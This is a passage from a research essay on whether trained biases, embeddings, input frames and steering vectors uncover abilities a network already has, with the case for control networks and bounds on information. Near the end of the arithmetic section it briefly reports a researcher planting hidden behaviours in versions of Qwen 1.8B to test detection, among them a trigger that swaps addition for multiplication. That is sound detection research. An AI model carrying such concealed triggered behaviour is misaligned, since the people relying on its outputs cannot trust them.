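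Zhong and Andreas attribute the pattern to what they call subspace selection. The trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute something useful. In the first task, ten directions accounted for 64 per cent of the variation after the first layer, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3 per cent. The embeddings therefore select directions that span many neurons, unlike the biases in the proof, which select individual neurons. The networks fail on tasks that need many directions at once.

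"Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers" concludes that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training. Whether that is right depends on how much training counts as elicitation. The parentheses task required training about 90,000 values on 10 million sequences. If that much counts, almost any network can balance parentheses, including a random one, so saying that a network can do it no longer distinguishes one that has learned the task from one that has not.

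### Reprogramming an image classifier

A network can also take on a new task through its input alone. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein used six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They placed a small image in the middle of a large one and trained the about 266,000 pixel values in the surrounding frame, leaving the network unchanged. They also assigned new meanings to ten of the ImageNet categories. When the task was to count squares, for example, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten.

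With the same frame around every image, the classifiers counted the squares correctly at least 97.6 per cent of the time. With other frames, they correctly classified 59 to 69 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and at least 95 per cent of handwritten digits. The table compares the digit results with two further tests, one in which Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the digits' pixels and one in which they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones.

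| Classifier | Trained, normal digits | Trained, shuffled digits | Random weights, normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 96.5% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

Shuffled digits look nothing like photographs, so a resemblance between the old and new images can't explain the success. In the first layer, the frame acts like a change of bias. In a purely linear network, it would shift the scores by the same amount for every digit, so it couldn't change how the network processes the digits. The frame works because later layers are nonlinear, and it affects which units respond to the digit.

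The last column seems to show that training on photographs gave the classifiers something the frame could use. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters, but they also suggested that the frame may have been hard to train simply because the random weights were badly scaled.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found evidence for the more mundane explanation. They repeated the digit task on six random networks, carefully choosing the starting values of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals as they pass through the network. With some settings, all six came close to the accuracy that Elsayed and colleagues had reported for trained classifiers. The comparison is not exact, because the best results came from enlarging the digit and blending it with the trained pixels instead of framing it with them. Still, random networks can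 do the task, even though five of the six original controls had failed at it.

Englert and Lazić also prove that a suitable program exists for simple random networks on certain two-class tasks. Their program leaves helpful units alone and gives unhelpful ones a negative bias, much as in the proof by Williams and colleagues. The hidden layer must have no more units than the input has entries, so that one input can set every unit's bias independently. Steering also amounts to a change of bias, but the MLP layers of a transformer usually have several times more units than the residual stream has entries, so one steering vector can't set all their biases independently. The theorem about learned biases therefore does not imply that a steering vector can teach a transformer any task.

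Training can even make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić show that prolonged training on certain simple datasets leaves each hidden unit pointing in one of two directions or doing nothing. On some new tasks, no program can then make the network do much better than guessing. A random network has more varied units for a program to use.

### A vector from one arithmetic prompt

The evidence for a hidden ability is better when the data used to make the change contain no answers. In an experiment on Qwen 1.8B, a small base model, a researcher trained 32 steering vectors on a single arithmetic prompt. The task was to add two pairs of numbers and multiply the sums, and the prompt encouraged the model to answer at once. In its simplest form, the training looked for the vector $v$ that solves

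$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = r}\ \sum_t \lVert h_t(v) - h_t(0)\rVert^2$$

where $h_t(v)$ is the activation at token $t$ in a later layer when the vector is added at an earlier one, and $r$ fixes the vector's length. The training therefore rewarded any large change in the later activations, whether or not the answer was right.

Seven of the 32 vectors made the model write out its working. One of them raised accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 per cent. A single prompt is very unlikely to have taught the model to multiply, especially since the training did not score its answers. The most likely explanation is that the vector switched the model from answering immediately to working in steps, most of which the model could already do.

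The size of the gain is less informative. The 11 per cent score without steering came from a prompt that discouraged the model from showing its working, so it understates what the unsteered model could do. The right comparison is an ordinary prompt with a worked solution. The marking may also have favoured the steered model, because it accepted any reply containing the right answer in one of three forms. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed wrongly and then worked out the correct result, so it had two chances to be marked correct instead of the one that a direct answer gets.

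If this method had failed to find an ability, that would have been weak evidence that the model lacked it. The researcher also planted hidden behaviours in versions of the model, and the method found simple ones, such as repeating a hostile phrase. It did not find one that replaced addition with multiplication in the model's working when it was given certain numbers.

### How much information can a change hold?

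The number of trained values limits how much a network can learn only if each value has limited precision. A single value with unlimited precision could encode the answers to a million yes-or-no questions in its digits. At 16 bits each, the 13 values trained with TinyLoRA hold at most 208 bits.

The training data also limit how much information a change can add. A label that names one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry at most about 166,000 bits, no matter how many values training adjusts. The table compares the number of bits each change can hold with the data used to choose it, counting 32 bits per value except for the mask.

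| Change | Trained values | Room for information | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| On–off mask on random weights | 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 50,000 labelled digits |
| Biases on random weights, one task | 32,000 | 1.0 million bits | Tens of thousands of labelled images |
| Embeddings of a random transformer, parentheses | 90,000 | 2.9 million bits | 10 million labelled sequences |
| Frame around a digit | 266,000 | 8.5 million bits | Tens of thousands of labelled digits |
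| Arithmetic steering vector | One vector | Tens of thousands of bits | One prompt, no marking of answers |

The arithmetic vector can hold more information than the mask that let a random network read digits, so its size does not show that the ability was already there. The last column gives a stronger argument that it was. Choosing the best of the 32 vectors by test score would add at most 5 bits of information, which is far too little to teach multiplication, although it could inflate the reported accuracy.

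Frozen weights are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a network already had an ability. A steering vector trained on thousands of marked answers can carry information about the task, just as a trained bias can. Using the same change for every question is not enough either, because a constant change can select a procedure that the network had never used. The biases and the frames were constant too, and they made networks classify images they had never seen.

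### Running the same change on a control network

The most direct check is to apply the intervention to a network that lacks the ability. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the original network had the ability by

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{network had the ability})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{network lacked it})}$$

Suppose the intervention works on 90 per cent of networks that already have the ability. If it also works on 80 per cent of those that lack it, a success multiplies the odds that a network already had the ability by only about 1.1. If it works on 3 per cent of those that lack it, the factor is 30. The success rate on networks that lack the ability has to be measured with a control, because it can't be reliably inferred from the small size of the intervention.

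The control must receive the same treatment, including the same data, number of trained values, precision, training steps and number of attempts. It must also be able to respond to that treatment. Most of the random classifiers tested in 2018 apparently failed because of how their signals were scaled. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves. Training the biases could make such a network produce a regular oscillation, but only if its random weights were large enough. Researchers should therefore first check that the intervention can make the control do something it is known to be able to do.

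A random network is usually too weak a control for a language model. In the arithmetic experiment, a copy of Qwen with random weights would produce nonsense, which would show only that the original had learned language. A better control would be a model of the same design trained on the same text with the arithmetic removed. If a vector made this model write out steps but get them wrong, the original model's correct arithmetic must have come from its earlier training. If the control's accuracy also rose to about 60 per cent, the gain would have to come from the vector or the marking.

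When the intervention uses many labelled examples, a good control network may also succeed. This would not show that the original network lacked the ability, because the two networks may have needed very different amounts of training. Researchers should then compare how many examples and trained parameters each network needed to reach the same accuracy, or compare the excess description length of their training.
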